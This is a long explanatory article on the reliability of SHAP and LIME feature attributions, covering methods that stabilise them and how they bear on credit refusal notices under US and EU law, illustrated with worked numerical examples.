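The correct answers also have to come from the model, which is easy to get wrong. In *Explainability in machine learning*, a June 2026 post on the Bank of England's staff blog, Cickovic and Serafino simulated datasets with 50,000 rows and 50 features, in which the outcome was a weighted sum of the features plus noise. They trained four kinds of model, applied SHAP, LIME and two other methods, and compared the resulting feature rankings with the weights that generated the data. Over 500 repetitions, the rankings matched almost perfectly when the features were independent. When the features were correlated, the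 median rank correlation typically fell to between 0.3 and 0.8, even though the median correlation between features was only about 0.2.

Cickovic and Serafino conclude that attribution methods perform poorly on realistic data. But their comparison can't show whether this is because the explainer misdescribes the model or because the model relies on different features from the ones that generated the data. If length of service drives resignations but a model uses years in the pension scheme, a faithful explanation would attribute the prediction to years in the pension scheme, and this test would count that as an error. Comparing the linear regression's explanations with its fitted weights would isolate the explainer's errors. The result is still a good warning to anyone who wants to use attributions to learn what drives a real-world outcome.

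For a real classifier with no known formula, an auditor can use feature removal:

1. Replace the top-ranked features with typical values.
2. Measure how far the prediction moves.
3. Do the same with an equal number of randomly chosen features, and compare.

SHAP passed this test in the freight study. But removing features one at a time can give misleading results. Here is what happens to Ben's score of 0.9 if the replacement values come from the colleague with eight years' service and no overtime:

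| Replaced | New score | Fall | SHAP attribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Length of service | 0.7 | 0.2 | 0.5 |
| Overtime | 0.9 | 0 | 0.3 |
| Both | 0.1 | 0.8 | 0.8 in total |

Replacing Ben's overtime alone doesn't change his score, because his short service is enough to keep it high. Overtime does affect the score once length of service is also replaced, and SHAP gives overtime 0.3 because it averages over both situations. An auditor who tests only overtime might wrongly conclude that the 0.3 is an error. Replacing several features together avoids this mistake.

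The test can also create impossible records when it replaces values. If the replacement values are also SHAP's background, the test favours SHAP over methods that use another reference. It doesn't check the order of the reasons, since removing the top three has the same effect whichever of them comes first.

SHAP explanations can be checked with almost no extra work, because the attributions and the base value should add up to the model's output. Hwang and colleagues discovered the mismatch between their neural networks this way. However, the check doesn't detect errors that leave the sum unchanged, such as swapping Ben's 0.5 and 0.3.

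The strongest test of an approximate explainer is to compare its attributions for a sample of people with those calculated using every combination of features and the full background dataset. This test doesn't check whether the background dataset was a good choice.

### What each repair can fix

| Repair | Variation it reduces | Risk to faithfulness | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact computation | Reruns of the explainer | None | Low for trees, often prohibitive for other models |
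| Larger random background | Reruns of the explainer | None | Grows in proportion to the background |
| Cluster averages as background | Reruns of the explainer | High | Low |
| Grouping correlated features | Retraining | Low, but the reasons are less specific | Low |
| Smoother model | Errors in the records | None, because the model itself changes | New validation, perhaps lower accuracy |
| Intervals | None, but they make it visible | None | Low to moderate |
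| Averaging over retrained models | Retraining | High if only one of the models makes the decisions | Dozens of training runs |

Exact computation is the obvious choice for tree models. For other models, it requires running the model once per person for every pairing of a feature combination with a background record. With the 16 features and 790 training records that Hwang and colleagues used for German Credit, that is about 52 million runs per person. A lender might accept this for one disputed case, but probably not for every applicant.

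A larger background is the next best option, and an organisation can build one up gradually. SHAP averages over background cases, so if each run tries every combination of features, averaging 16 runs, each with a different 100 cases, gives the same result as one run with all 1,600. The organisation can therefore keep its earlier runs and add more for people whose top reasons are nearly tied.

Carefully selecting the background is less dependable. Hwang and colleagues tried "compress then explain", which picks real records that together resemble the full data. On Give Me Some Credit, it reduced the share of pairs of runs whose main reasons differed from 42.9% to 32.0%. That share rose slightly on German Credit, from 4.4% to 4.9%, and on Diabetes, from 5.9% to 7.3%.

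Fixing the random seed makes every rerun match but doesn't remove the instability, since another seed might still have given the applicant a different main reason. A fixed seed is useful for reproducing an old explanation, provided that someone has first tested whether other seeds change it.

Switching to conditional SHAP made explanations slightly more stable on Diabetes. Averaged over two neural networks, 83.9% of pairs of runs had the same top three features, against 77.0% for marginal SHAP. The two methods also used different sampling settings, so conditioning may not explain the whole difference. Conditional SHAP can also still give credit to features that the model doesn't use.

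### Grouping correlated features

In the pension example, the same employee had attributions of (2, 0), (0, 2) and (1, 1) under three models. If SHAP treats service and pension membership as one feature and replaces them together, the group gets an attribution of 2 in all three models. The explanation is then stable across the models and still faithful to each. SHAP also no longer has to run the models on employees with three years' service and one year in the pension scheme.

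Cickovic and Serafino recommend reporting explanations for groups of features, such as credit behaviour or socioeconomic status, but they note that defining sensible groups can itself become a research task when many features are correlated.

The choice of feature groups can change the main reason given for a decision. Five features with attributions of 0.05 each total 0.25 as a group, which outranks a single feature with 0.20. A group can also hide effects in opposite directions, since +0.30 and −0.30 add up to zero. An organisation should therefore define the groups before it sees any explanations, and check each group for large attributions that cancel out.

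The larger drawback is that a group reason may be too vague to use. "Employment conditions" is a more stable reason than "low pay", but it gives Carla's manager much less to discuss with her. Groups work best when their members mean nearly the same thing to the reader, such as monthly and annual salary.

### Changing the model instead of the explanation

Smoothing over the step at two years in Ben's explanation would misdescribe his classifier. Replacing the classifier with a smoother one would make the explanation more stable and keep it accurate. A logistic regression, for example, treats 1.9 and 2 years almost identically, so its explanation correctly shows almost no change between them.

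A readable model is easy to explain faithfully, but if its features are correlated, retraining it may still change the reasons for its decisions. Caraker and colleagues give a formula for linear models in which the variance of the difference between two features' weights is proportional to 1/(1 − ρ), where ρ is their correlation. At a correlation of 0.9, the variance is ten times what it would be for uncorrelated features, so a company needs ten times as many records to compare the weights equally well. Lasso, which LIME uses to select features, can be even less stable. It tends to keep one of two correlated features and set the other's weight to zero, and slightly different data can reverse the choice.

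Using a bigger model doesn't make explanations more stable. In *First-Mover Bias in Gradient Boosting Explanations*, Caraker, Arnold and Rhoads (2026) trained single boosted models with about 15,000 trees on simulated data with strongly correlated features. Across repeated runs, these models' importance rankings were slightly less stable than those of ordinary tuned models, with a stability score of 0.938 compared with 0.958. Shallower trees may help, since the first-chosen feature's advantage in another of their simulations was smallest with trees three levels deep.

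A new model also makes new predictions, so the organisation has to validate it again. If a smoother model is about as accurate as the old one, switching is often the best fix, because it makes the explanations more stable without hiding how the model behaves.

### Putting intervals around attributions

Intervals show how uncertain the attributions are without changing them. *Reliable Post hoc Explanations* (Slack, Hilgard and colleagues, 2020) introduced BayesLIME and BayesSHAP, which treat the errors of the fitted linear model as random and calculate a range of plausible values for each coefficient. For one defendant in the COMPAS data, the intervals from 100 altered copies of the record overlapped, so it wasn't clear which feature mattered most. With 2,000 copies, being female clearly mattered most.

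The method also estimates how many more copies a user needs:

Additional copies = 4e² / (w × (W/1.96)²) − copies so far

Here e² is the average squared error of the fit, w is the average closeness weight of the copies, and 1.96 is the value for 95% intervals. In the formula, W is the distance from the middle of the interval to either end, although Slack and colleagues call it the width. Suppose e² is 0.05 and w is 0.5 after 200 copies. An interval of ±0.05 then takes another 415 copies, and one of ±0.025 takes another 2,259.

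An explanation can have narrow intervals and still be poor. As the number of copies grows, the intervals shrink towards zero width even if a straight line describes the classifier badly. Slack and colleagues therefore report the misfit as a separate error term, which a dashboard should show alongside the intervals. The intervals also apply to one fixed model and record, so they don't account for rounding errors in the record or the effect of retraining.

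More recent methods cover other sources of uncertainty. *Interval-valued SHAP in Tree-Based Models* (2026) uses SHAP intervals to separate robust from fragile reasons for one person at a chosen level of uncertainty, and compares the intervals with the variation after retraining on resampled data. For global explanations, *φ-Table* (2025) fits a regression to the model's outputs, using features that SHAP selected, and reports standard errors and confidence intervals. These intervals don't account for the chance that SHAP would have selected other features, because the selection happens before the regression is fitted.

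Conformal methods use held-out cases to set the width of the intervals, and they guarantee how often the intervals contain the right value without assuming a normal distribution. According to *Uncertainty-Aware Multimodal Learning via Conformal Shapley Intervals* (2026), earlier work from 2023 did this for individual features, with a guarantee that holds on average over all cases. Coverage can therefore be 95% overall but much lower for an unusual applicant. The 2026 paper adapts the intervals to each case, but it does so for whole types of data, such as images or text, rather than for individual features.

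Caraker and colleagues tested a method that leaves two features unranked when the intervals around their importance scores overlap. On simulated data with correlated features, single models reversed the order of 16% to 19% of feature pairs. The interval method reversed at most about 3% of the pairs it ranked, but it left nearly half of all pairs unranked. Resampling the explanations of a single trained model didn't reduce the reversals, because the disagreement came from differences between models.

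### Averaging over retrained models

If retraining keeps changing the reasons, an organisation can train many models and average their attributions. Caraker and colleagues call their version DASH, for Diversified Aggregation of SHAP. The full procedure is:

1. Train 200 XGBoost models with random settings, and let each tree use only 10% to 50% of the features. Different models then rely on different members of a correlated group.
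2. Discard the models whose performance is too far below the best.
3. From the rest, choose up to 30 that use the features as differently as possible.
4. Average their SHAP values.

On a set of tumour measurements, DASH raised the stability of the importance ranking from 0.376 to 0.925. Retraining with different seeds and averaging the results reached about 0.86, so most of the benefit came from averaging independent models and little from the selection steps. The "accuracy" that Caraker and colleagues report on simulated data measures agreement with a target they chose, in which correlated features share credit equally. It doesn't show whether the averages are faithful to any particular model.

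The number of models needed depends on how close two features are. As before, let D be the average difference between their attributions and s its standard deviation from model to model. Averaging M independent models reduces the standard deviation to s/√M, so the average has the wrong order with probability Φ(−D√M/s). For this to be at most 5%, D√M/s has to be at least 1.645. Squaring and rearranging gives the formula in the paper:

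M = 2.71 × s²/D²

| D as a share of s | Models needed |
|---|---|
| 1 | 3 |
| 0.5 | 11 |
| 0.2 | 68 |
| 0.1 | 271 |

A gap of 0.2s therefore requires averaging 68 models. Even then, two separate averages of 68 models would disagree 9.5% of the time, because either could be wrong. Reducing that to 5% takes 95 models. If D is zero, no number of models is enough, and the organisation should report a tie.

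Caraker and colleagues suggest estimating D and s from a pilot of five models, which is too few for close pairs. If the true gap is 0.2s, its estimate from five models has a standard error of 0.45s, so a pilot could easily produce an estimate of 0.6s. The formula would then give a sample size of only eight models, and averaging them would put the pair in the wrong order 29% of the time.

The evidence for the formula is also weaker for such pairs. For two tumour measurements with D/s of about 0.15, the formula gives a requirement of roughly 120 models and predicts that averages of 50 will have the wrong order about 14% of the time. Caraker and colleagues report no reversals at 50 and treat this as consistent with the formula. But they had trained 50 models for their validation, so if they drew these without replacement, every average of 50 used the same models and the order could not reverse.

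To save time, they propose starting with five models and adding more only for unclear pairs. They expect to need an average of 11.75 models per dataset, or about twelve times as much training as a single model.

### Whose decision does an average explain?

An average explanation can be wrong for an individual model, as the pension example shows. The average of (2, 0), (0, 2) and (1, 1) is (1, 1). If the company uses the model that outputs years of service, (1, 1) gives half the credit to pension membership, which that model does not use. The explanation would remain stable under retraining, but it would give the employee a false reason for the decision.

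Caraker and colleagues say a strength of DASH is that it leaves the deployed model unchanged. That is reasonable for a general question, such as which features tend to matter in models trained on these records. To explain what one specific model learned, they instead advise reporting that model's own SHAP values with a warning about instability.

The company could also use the average model for its decisions. If the background and units are the same, the average of several models' Shapley values equals the Shapley values of a model that outputs their average score. In the pension example, the average of the three outputs is (x₁ + x₂)/2, and its attributions are (1, 1). A company that predicts with the average of 68 models can therefore give explanations that are stable under retraining and faithful. Each prediction then takes 68 model runs, which is practical for small tree models but may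 not be for large neural networks.

This works only for each person's signed SHAP values. Averaging global importances, which ignore the signs, doesn't explain anyone's prediction.

### A reliability score and its cut-offs

Some explanations remain fragile after every affordable repair, and the organisation then has to decide whether to give a reason at all. Thackshanaramana proposes a score for this decision, the Explanation Reliability Score R(x). It takes several models that predict the same class for a person, calculates the rank correlation between the attributions of each pair, and averages the results. The suggested rules are:

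- Above 0.7, report the explanation with confidence.
- Between 0.5 and 0.7, treat it as tentative and disclose the uncertainty.
- Below 0.5, don't present any single model's explanation as definitive.

To validate the score, Thackshanaramana calculated it from four models and checked whether a fifth agreed. The fifth model agreed in 89.2% of cases with a score above 0.7 and in 34.1% of cases with a score below 0.5. This difference is large, but the cut-offs came from the same datasets, so the score may do worse on others, as Thackshanaramana acknowledges. The overall rate may also hide weaker agreement between different kinds of model. Four of the five were tree models, and agreement among them is poor evidence that a logistic regression would agree as well.

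The paper's worked example contains an error. It concerns a defendant in the COMPAS data whom all five models classify as high-risk, and it gives the attributions from two of them:

| Feature | XGBoost | Rank | Logistic regression | Rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prior convictions | 0.38 | 1 | 0.29 | 2 |
| Age | 0.24 | 2 | 0.42 | 1 |
| Charge degree | 0.18 | 3 | 0.08 | 4 |
| Juvenile felonies | 0.11 | 4 | not listed | 6 |
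| Sex | 0.09 | 5 | 0.16 | 3 |
| Race | not listed | 6 | 0.05 | 5 |

Thackshanaramana gives the rank correlation as 0.30. If the feature missing from each model's list is ranked last, the squared rank differences add up to 12, and the correlation is 1 − (6 × 12)/(6 × 35), or about 0.66. Using only the four features that both models list gives 0.60. The defendant's stated score, an average over ten pairs of models, is 0.38. If the other nine correlations are right, correcting this one raises the score to about 0.42, which is still below 0.5.

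A more serious problem is that the corrected correlation is high even though the two models give different main reasons. It is more than twice the printed value and well above 0.5. Rank correlation counts every position equally, so swapping the top two features hardly changes it. With 20 features, two rankings that differ only in the order of the first two have a correlation of 0.998. A score above 0.7 therefore doesn't mean that the main reason is the same.

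The score also depends on who chooses the comparison models. Thackshanaramana's average correlations for each pair of models imply these average scores:

| Comparison models | Average R(x) |
|---|---|
| XGBoost, LightGBM and CatBoost | 0.72 |
| The same three and a random forest | 0.66 |
| All four and a logistic regression | 0.56 |

The average explanation counts as reliable with the first set and as tentative with the other two, although the deployed model could be the same XGBoost model in every case. A company that wanted high scores could get them by comparing three kinds of boosted trees. Anyone who reports R(x) should name the models, choose them in advance and check that they are about equally accurate.

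### When to withhold a reason

A low R(x) doesn't show that the deployed model's explanation is wrong. An exact explanation of the XGBoost model correctly describes why that model classified the defendant as high-risk, whatever a logistic regression would have done, so withholding it would hide a true reason. The disagreement does rule out a broader claim, for example that prior convictions would be the main reason for the classification under any sensible model.

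The right response depends on the cause of the problem:

| Finding | Response |
|---|---|
| The explanation fails a faithfulness test | Withhold it and repair the explainer |
| The main reason changes when the explainer reruns | Run it more often, and if two reasons stay nearly tied, give both without an order |
| A plausible record error changes the main reason | Check the record, and give both reasons if the doubt remains |
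| Only retrained or alternative models disagree | Give the deployed model's reason, and don't present it as a cause |
| No small set of reasons is stable | Withhold the ranking and have a person review the case |

Withholding part of an explanation is often enough. An organisation can leave out the size of each contribution, then the order, and then any reason that doesn't appear consistently. Hwang and colleagues illustrate the last step by keeping only features that rank in the top three in at least four of five runs. They don't present this as a tested threshold, and five runs are too few for it. A feature with a 70% chance of ranking in the top three on any run would pass 53% of the time. Requiring at least 16 of 20 runs lowers that to about 24%.

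A manager can talk to Carla instead of relying on a ranked reason for her risk score. But where the law requires reasons for a decision, the organisation can't leave them out. It has to hold back the automated decision until a person has reviewed the case, or use a model it can explain.

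## Giving reasons to a refused credit applicant

A US lender that refuses a loan must send the applicant an adverse action notice, a letter giving the main reasons. Lenders must also send one to an existing customer after some changes that make the customer's credit worse.

Hwang and colleagues illustrate the difficulty with a refused applicant they call Alice, whose record comes from the German Credit dataset. The classifier rated her a bad risk with high confidence. One SHAP run gave her top three reasons as loan amount, existing credit lines and loan length. A second run, with the same model and record, gave her savings, checking account and credit history. Alice is their opening example, so her case is probably more extreme than most, but a lender would still have to write to her with reasons for the refusal.

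### From the score to the letter

A typical procedure has five steps:

1. The classifier scores the application, and the lender refuses it because the predicted risk is above a cut-off.
2. An explainer divides the gap between this score and a reference score among the features.
3. Software sorts related features into groups. Each group has a reason code, which stands for a sentence such as "Savings balance too low".
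4. The software ranks the groups by how much they raised the risk and keeps the first few.
5. It prints the sentences for those groups in the letter.

Hwang and colleagues give only the order of Alice's reasons, so the attributions below are invented to match:

| Group | Feature | Run A | Run B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Loan terms | Amount | 0.060 | 0.050 |
| | Length | 0.054 | 0.047 |
| | **Total** | **0.114** | **0.097** |
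| Account balances | Savings | 0.050 | 0.060 |
| | Checking account | 0.048 | 0.057 |
| | **Total** | **0.098** | **0.117** |
| Borrowing record | Existing credit lines | 0.056 | 0.045 |
| | Credit history | 0.046 | 0.055 |
| | **Total** | **0.102** | **0.100** |

No feature's contribution changes by more than 0.011 between runs, but the top three in run A are the bottom three of these six in run B. Removing features wouldn't show which list is right, because run A's top three account for 0.156 of Alice's score, averaged over the two runs, and run B's account for 0.158. Each list includes three features that raised her risk and leaves out three others that raised it about as much.

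Grouping removes some of this instability. Existing credit lines and credit history swap places, but their total barely changes. Grouping doesn't help with the loan terms, because those two features fall together. A letter that listed three groups would still give Alice the same reasons after either run.

Shortening the list makes the instability worse. If the letter has room for only two groups, run A gives loan terms and borrowing record, while run B gives account balances and borrowing record. A difference of less than 0.02 therefore changes one of the two groups in the letter. The order of the steps also matters. A lender that picks the top three features and then looks up their codes gets the same two unstable pairs, because it cuts the list before grouping the features.

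Ending the list of reasons at a fixed position can make it unreliable. Suppose six features are exactly tied and noise puts them in a random order. There are 20 ways to choose three of the six, so a second run has a 1 in 20 chance of choosing the same three as the first, and a 1 in 20 chance of choosing the other three. With four reasons, any two lists must share at least two. It is safer to end the list at a clear gap between attributions.

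Grouping also makes exact computation practical. Without it, the 16 features in German Credit require about 52 million model runs per person. If a lender sorts the features into eight groups and replaces each group as a whole, there are only 2⁸ = 256 combinations, which require about 202,000 runs with the same 790 background records. At the speed Hwang and colleagues reported for Give Me Some Credit, this would take about 20 seconds per applicant, so one graphics processor could handle more than 4,000 refusals a day.

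### Whom to compare the applicant with

An exact calculation still needs a reference point to compare the applicant's scores with. The official commentary on Regulation B, the main US rule on these notices, describes two ways to choose one. A lender may look for the factors on which the applicant scored furthest below the average of people who narrowly passed, or furthest below the average of all applicants. The commentary doesn't require either method.

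The choice can change the main reason. Take a linear model in which the log-odds of default rise by 0.04 for each percentage point of the card limit in use, and fall by 0.2 for each year of credit history:

| | Refused applicant | Average of those who just passed | Very good borrower |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of card limit in use | 70% | 55% | 15% |
| Years of credit history | 4 | 6 | 20 |
| Attribution to card use | | 0.6 | 2.2 |
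| Attribution to credit history | | 0.4 | 3.2 |

The applicant's main problem is card use when she is compared with people who just passed, but a short credit history when she is compared with a very good borrower. She can't do much about a short history except wait.

Shanklin, Němeček and Biega (2026), in *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness*, argue for a reference close to the passing mark, because a notice should explain why the lender refused the application instead of approving it and show the applicant where she fell short. They examine a procedure developed by researchers at the US bank Wells Fargo, which later applied to patent it. The procedure allows a reference close to the passing mark, but its published example uses a favourable profile at the 75th percentile of every feature.

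*Conditional Weight of Evidence for Gradient-Boosted Credit Models* (2026) combines both ideas. It compares each refused applicant with 50 applicants who nearly or just passed (30 in one dataset), replaces whole groups of features at a time, and averages the results. Some combinations of values across groups may still be implausible. The paper tests choosing the 50 at random and choosing them by similarity to the applicant in the model's trees. A random choice brings back some sampling noise, so a lender should use the same 50 for every rerun or include everyone who nearly or just passed.

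### What US law requires

Two statutes apply, and they ask for slightly different lists:

| | Equal Credit Opportunity Act, through Regulation B | Fair Credit Reporting Act |
|---|---|---|
| What the list explains | The lender's decision | A credit score that the decision relied on |
| Number of reasons | No fixed number, though the commentary discourages more than four | Generally no more than four, plus the number of credit inquiries if that was a key factor |
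| Order | None prescribed | By importance |

Regulation B requires a lender to give the specific, principal reasons for refusing credit, and these must "relate to and accurately describe the factors actually considered or scored". The lender may not leave out a factor that was a principal reason. It doesn't have to explain how or why a factor counted against the applicant, so the letter doesn't need to include attributions.

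The ban on leaving out principal reasons is the hardest requirement for Alice's lender to meet. If six factors matter almost equally, a letter listing any three is accurate about those three but arguably incomplete.

The requirement to be specific limits a lender's use of grouping. In the commentary's example, a lender that considers only bank references should cite "insufficient bank references", not the broader "insufficient credit references". "Borrowing record" would probably be too vague for the same reason. A lender can use that group to calculate and rank the reasons, but the letter should name the credit lines and the late payments.

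### Which US guidance still stands

The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), the federal regulator for consumer lending, issued two circulars on notices and algorithms. Circular 2022-03 stated that lenders must give accurate reasons however complex their model is. Circular 2023-03 covered the checklist of reasons in the CFPB's sample forms. The CFPB's *Withdrawn Guidance* lists both as withdrawn on 12 May 2025.

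In the Federal Register (2025), the CFPB withdrew dozens of documents, including these two circulars, but didn't claim that the circulars misread the law. Its stated reasons were that it wanted only guidance that reduces the burden on companies, that it was cutting back enforcement, and that nobody had a right to rely on non-binding documents. It added that the withdrawals were "not necessarily final".

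The legal duties didn't change, because the circulars mostly restated a statute and a regulation that are still in force. The second circular, published by the CFPB (2024) in the Federal Register, still shows how a regulator read the statute and regulation. In its example, a lender's model refuses someone because of their profession. The lender would likely break the law by ticking "insufficient projected income", even if it believed that the profession mattered because of future income. The regulation's commentary, also still in force, rules out ticking the closest reason on the form if it isn't the real one.

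*CFPB Issues AI Underwriting Guidance On Adverse Action Notices* (Liput, July 2026) describes a new CFPB circular from May 2026. The description closely matches the withdrawn 2022 circular, so lenders should find the official text before citing the new one. Their duties are the same whether or not the new circular exists, since CFPB circulars don't create legal requirements.

Regulation B itself changed on 21 July 2026. According to the law firm Cooley's *CFPB Finalizes Significant Changes to Regulation B*, the new rule did three things:

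- It removed the "effects test", under which a neutral-looking policy could be illegal because it disproportionately harmed a protected group.
- It narrowed the ban on discouraging people from applying.
- It restricted special credit programmes for disadvantaged groups.

Shanklin and colleagues confirm that the rule kept the notice requirements and the ban on treating people differently because of a protected trait.

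Two lawsuits are challenging the rule. Consumer Finance Monitor reports that the National Fair Housing Alliance and others sued in Washington on 27 May 2026. *Trump Administration Sued Over Rollback of Fair Lending Protections* (Rouzer, 2026) announced a second suit, which the National Urban League and a Massachusetts association filed on 29 October. Both suits concern protections that the rule removed or narrowed, so their outcome shouldn't affect the duty to give reasons.

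### What EU law requires

In February 2025 the EU's Court of Justice decided *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (C-203/22). A mobile phone company had refused a woman a €10-a-month contract because an automated assessment by Dun & Bradstreet rated her credit as too weak. The GDPR entitles people to "meaningful information about the logic involved" in such automated decisions.

The Court ruled that the woman could demand an intelligible explanation of the procedure and principles that the company actually applied to her data. Neither a mathematical formula nor a detailed description of every step is enough. A company that claims the information is a trade secret must give it to the data protection authority or the court, which then weighs the interests on both sides.

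The Court also suggested that a company might satisfy the duty by telling people how far different data would have changed the result. For example, a lender could tell Alice that it would have approved a loan of half the size. Such a statement avoids the problem of her two lists because the lender can check it by running the model once on the changed application, without background data or sampling. It can still be wrong if her record contains an error, and it is useless if the change is impossible for her.

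The AI Act classes systems that assess people's creditworthiness as high-risk, except those that detect fraud. Its Article 86 therefore gives refused applicants the same right to an explanation that employees have, unless other EU law already provides that right. The postponed rules for high-risk systems apply from 2 December 2027. In practice, Article 86 probably applies from that date too, because it covers only systems that count as high-risk. Lawyers may disagree, because the article is in a different chapter from the main high-risk requirements.

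Lenders may have to act sooner under the revised Consumer Credit Directive, which member states were due to apply from 20 November 2026. If a lender uses automated processing to assess creditworthiness, consumers can ask for a clear explanation, give their own view and ask for a person to review the decision.

None of these US or EU rules requires a lender to test whether its reasons are stable by rerunning the explainer, adding realistic errors to the record or retraining the model. But they do require the reasons to be accurate, and if the explainer gives Alice two different lists for one decision, that is evidence that at least one list omits something important. A lender that never reruns its explainer won't have that evidence.

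A direct legal test of stability could also backfire. Lenders could pass it by sending everyone the same few vague reasons.

### How fragile reasons harm applicants

**Wasted effort.** With the first list, Alice might apply again next week for a smaller, shorter loan, while with the second she might spend a year building up her savings. Neither list gives her both options. Even if the reasons are correct, acting on them doesn't guarantee approval. If her predicted risk is above 0.9 and the effects add together, fixing everything on either list would lower it by only about 0.16, and most lenders would refuse her again.

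**Missed errors.** Applicants are often the only people who can spot a mistake in their own records, but they need to know where to look. Shanklin and colleagues give an example in which a short credit history and high card use together raise the log-odds of default by 4, but neither has any effect alone. Late payments raise them by 3 and recent credit inquiries by 2.5, whatever else is in the record:

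| Factor | Shapley attribution | Fall in log-odds if only this factor improves |
|---|---|---|
| Late payments | 3 | 3 |
| Credit inquiries | 2.5 | 2.5 |
| Short credit history | 2 | 4 |
| High card use | 2 | 4 |

A letter with two reasons lists late payments and inquiries. If the figure for card use is a reporting error and the applicant is 3.5 above the cut-off, correcting it would get her the loan. But the letter doesn't mention card use, so she has no reason to check it. A stability test wouldn't catch this problem, because an exact explainer would produce the same letter every time. Listing four reasons would catch it, as would checking what happens when each factor improves on its own.

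Ranking factors by the last column instead has the same weakness as removing features one at a time. If either of two faults is enough to trigger a penalty, the letter would omit both. It is safer to calculate both columns and look closely at any factor that ranks high in only one.

**Hidden discrimination.** Congress required reasons partly because lenders who must explain their decisions are less likely to discriminate. This works only if the refusal letter gives the real reasons. Suppose a postcode that stands in for race is among the top three reasons in half of the runs. If the lender bases each letter on a single run, half of the letters will omit the postcode, and the applicants who receive them won't know to challenge it.

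The stated reasons may matter more now that other protections are weaker. *FTC, like CFPB and others, won't enforce disparate impact* (Berry, 2026) reported in August that the Federal Trade Commission has stopped enforcing claims based on unequal effects. This adds to the change to Regulation B. According to Cooley, federal rules still prohibit intentional discrimination, including through proxies that a lender designs or applies for that purpose, and state laws and the Fair Housing Act may still cover unequal effects. But a letter about one person can't reveal a pattern across thousands of applicants, so it is a poor substitute for testing the model.

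If several explanations are available, staff can choose the one that causes the least trouble. In a Bank of England staff working paper, *Deep learning model fragility and implications for financial stability and regulation* (2023), Kumar, Koshiyama and colleagues warn that a model's builder could pick whichever explanation is most likely to pass internal checks. They trained neural networks that differed only in minor settings. The networks made similar predictions, but their explanations differed, even when only the random seed had changed. Simpler, readable models had similar accuracy and stable explanations.

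Kumar and colleagues describe an incentive but don't show that any lender has acted on it. They also leave open how much of the variation came from the explainer. But choosing a convenient explanation would be easy. If a harmless-looking list appears in one out of five runs, an analyst who runs the explainer ten times has an 89% chance of getting it at least once. The file would then contain a genuine SHAP result, and a reviewer who saw only that result couldn't tell that the analyst had selected it.

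### The case for the deployed model's own reasons

A lender could object that much of this is irrelevant because Regulation B requires the reasons to be factors that this lender scored in this decision. If an exact calculation shows that late payments raised an applicant's risk the most, the notice can truthfully give late payments as a reason. A different factor may matter most in other models, but a low R(x) score doesn't make the notice false.

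This seems right, both as a reading of the rule and as a policy. Anyone who audits notices should therefore distinguish disagreement between models from errors in explaining the model that made the decision.

But the argument applies only to lenders who have a true account of their model. Alice's lender doesn't, because its two samples conflict. The argument also doesn't justify errors in the record. A model may really have counted high card use, but if the figure was wrong, the applicant needs to know that it affected the decision.

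Whether the stated reasons count as true also depends on how faithfulness is measured. Shanklin and colleagues analysed eight published measures. Some test whether the attributions predict how the score changes, others whether changing the named features moves the score, and others whether those features alone are enough to keep it high. One explanation can do better than another on one measure and worse on a different one. In the card-use example, the two-reason letter is the best possible by Shapley attribution, but it names the two factors that would help least if corrected alone. The law doesn't settle which ranking identifies the principal reasons, so a lender has to choose a method and be able to defend it.

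The argument also doesn't answer the complaint by Kumar and colleagues that lenders may reject people for arbitrary reasons. If some of ten equally accurate models would have refused Alice and others would have approved her, a letter that accurately explains one model's refusal doesn't make that refusal less arbitrary. Whoever approves the model should address this problem before the lender uses it.

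Lenders can test explanation software before they rely on it. FinRegLab, a US research organisation, and the economists Laura Blattner and Jann Spiess tested commercial and open-source tools on lending models for *Machine Learning Explainability & Fairness* (2023). They checked whether each tool identified features that mattered to the model, gave consistent results, and produced information lenders could use. Some tools reliably identified features behind a refusal, but no tool was best at every task. A lender therefore needs test results for its own model.

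### What the audit file should record

A reviewer who opens the file two years later should be able to reproduce the letter and see which choices the lender made before it knew the result.

| Record | Why a reviewer needs it |
|---|---|
| The exact model version, score and cut-off | The reasons must describe the model that made the decision |
| The applicant's data as the model received them, with any later corrections | A correct explanation of wrong data looks the same as any other |
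| The reference cases and the reason for choosing them | A different reference can change the main reason |
| The explainer's version, settings and random seeds | Without them, nobody can repeat the calculation |
| Every run, including discarded ones, and the number planned in advance | A missing run may be a sign of selection |
| The list of feature groups and the date it took effect | Regrouping after the fact can push a factor up or down |
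| Attributions for all groups, including those below the cut | They show whether the letter left out a near-tie |
| Results of the faithfulness test and of realistic changes to the data | They show whether the reasons were accurate and how easily an error could change them |
| The letter, and the name of anyone who edited it | The final wording can be vaguer than the calculation |

Regulation B generally requires lenders to keep records of consumer applications for 25 months after they notify the applicant. Lenders have to keep the reference cases and the model for as long as they keep the letters that depend on them, and they can easily lose both when they retrain the model.

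The file for the whole loan book should also give the share of refused applicants whose set of printed reasons changed in testing. Overall feature rankings, even stable ones like those in the Taiwanese card study, can't replace this figure.

### When a fragile case still needs a notice

US lenders generally have 30 days after receiving a complete application to notify the applicant, which is enough time to deal with a fragile case properly:

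1. **Remove the sampling noise.** Calculate the group attributions exactly, with a fixed reference. If that is too slow, average a number of runs that the lender chose in advance.
2. **Check the data behind the leading reasons.** If an ordinary error in one figure would change them, verify that figure before refusing. The correction may change the decision as well.
3. **Look at the cut.** If the last reason on the list and the first one below it are nearly tied, include both. A fifth reason is better than an arbitrary omission, since Regulation B only discourages long lists.
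4. **Make each reason specific.** Replace the group's name with the features in it that mattered.
5. **If there are still no clear principal reasons, don't refuse on the score alone.** Have an underwriter assess the application, and give the reasons that the underwriter actually relied on. If the underwriter merely confirms the score, the model's factors are still the real reasons, and the problem remains.

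For Alice, the first step would probably show six factors of nearly equal weight in three groups. Her letter could then list the amount and length of the loan she asked for, the low balances in her savings and checking accounts, and her repayment history and existing credit lines. It could also state that the reasons are in no particular order. The list would be longer than either original list, but she could check every item against her own records.
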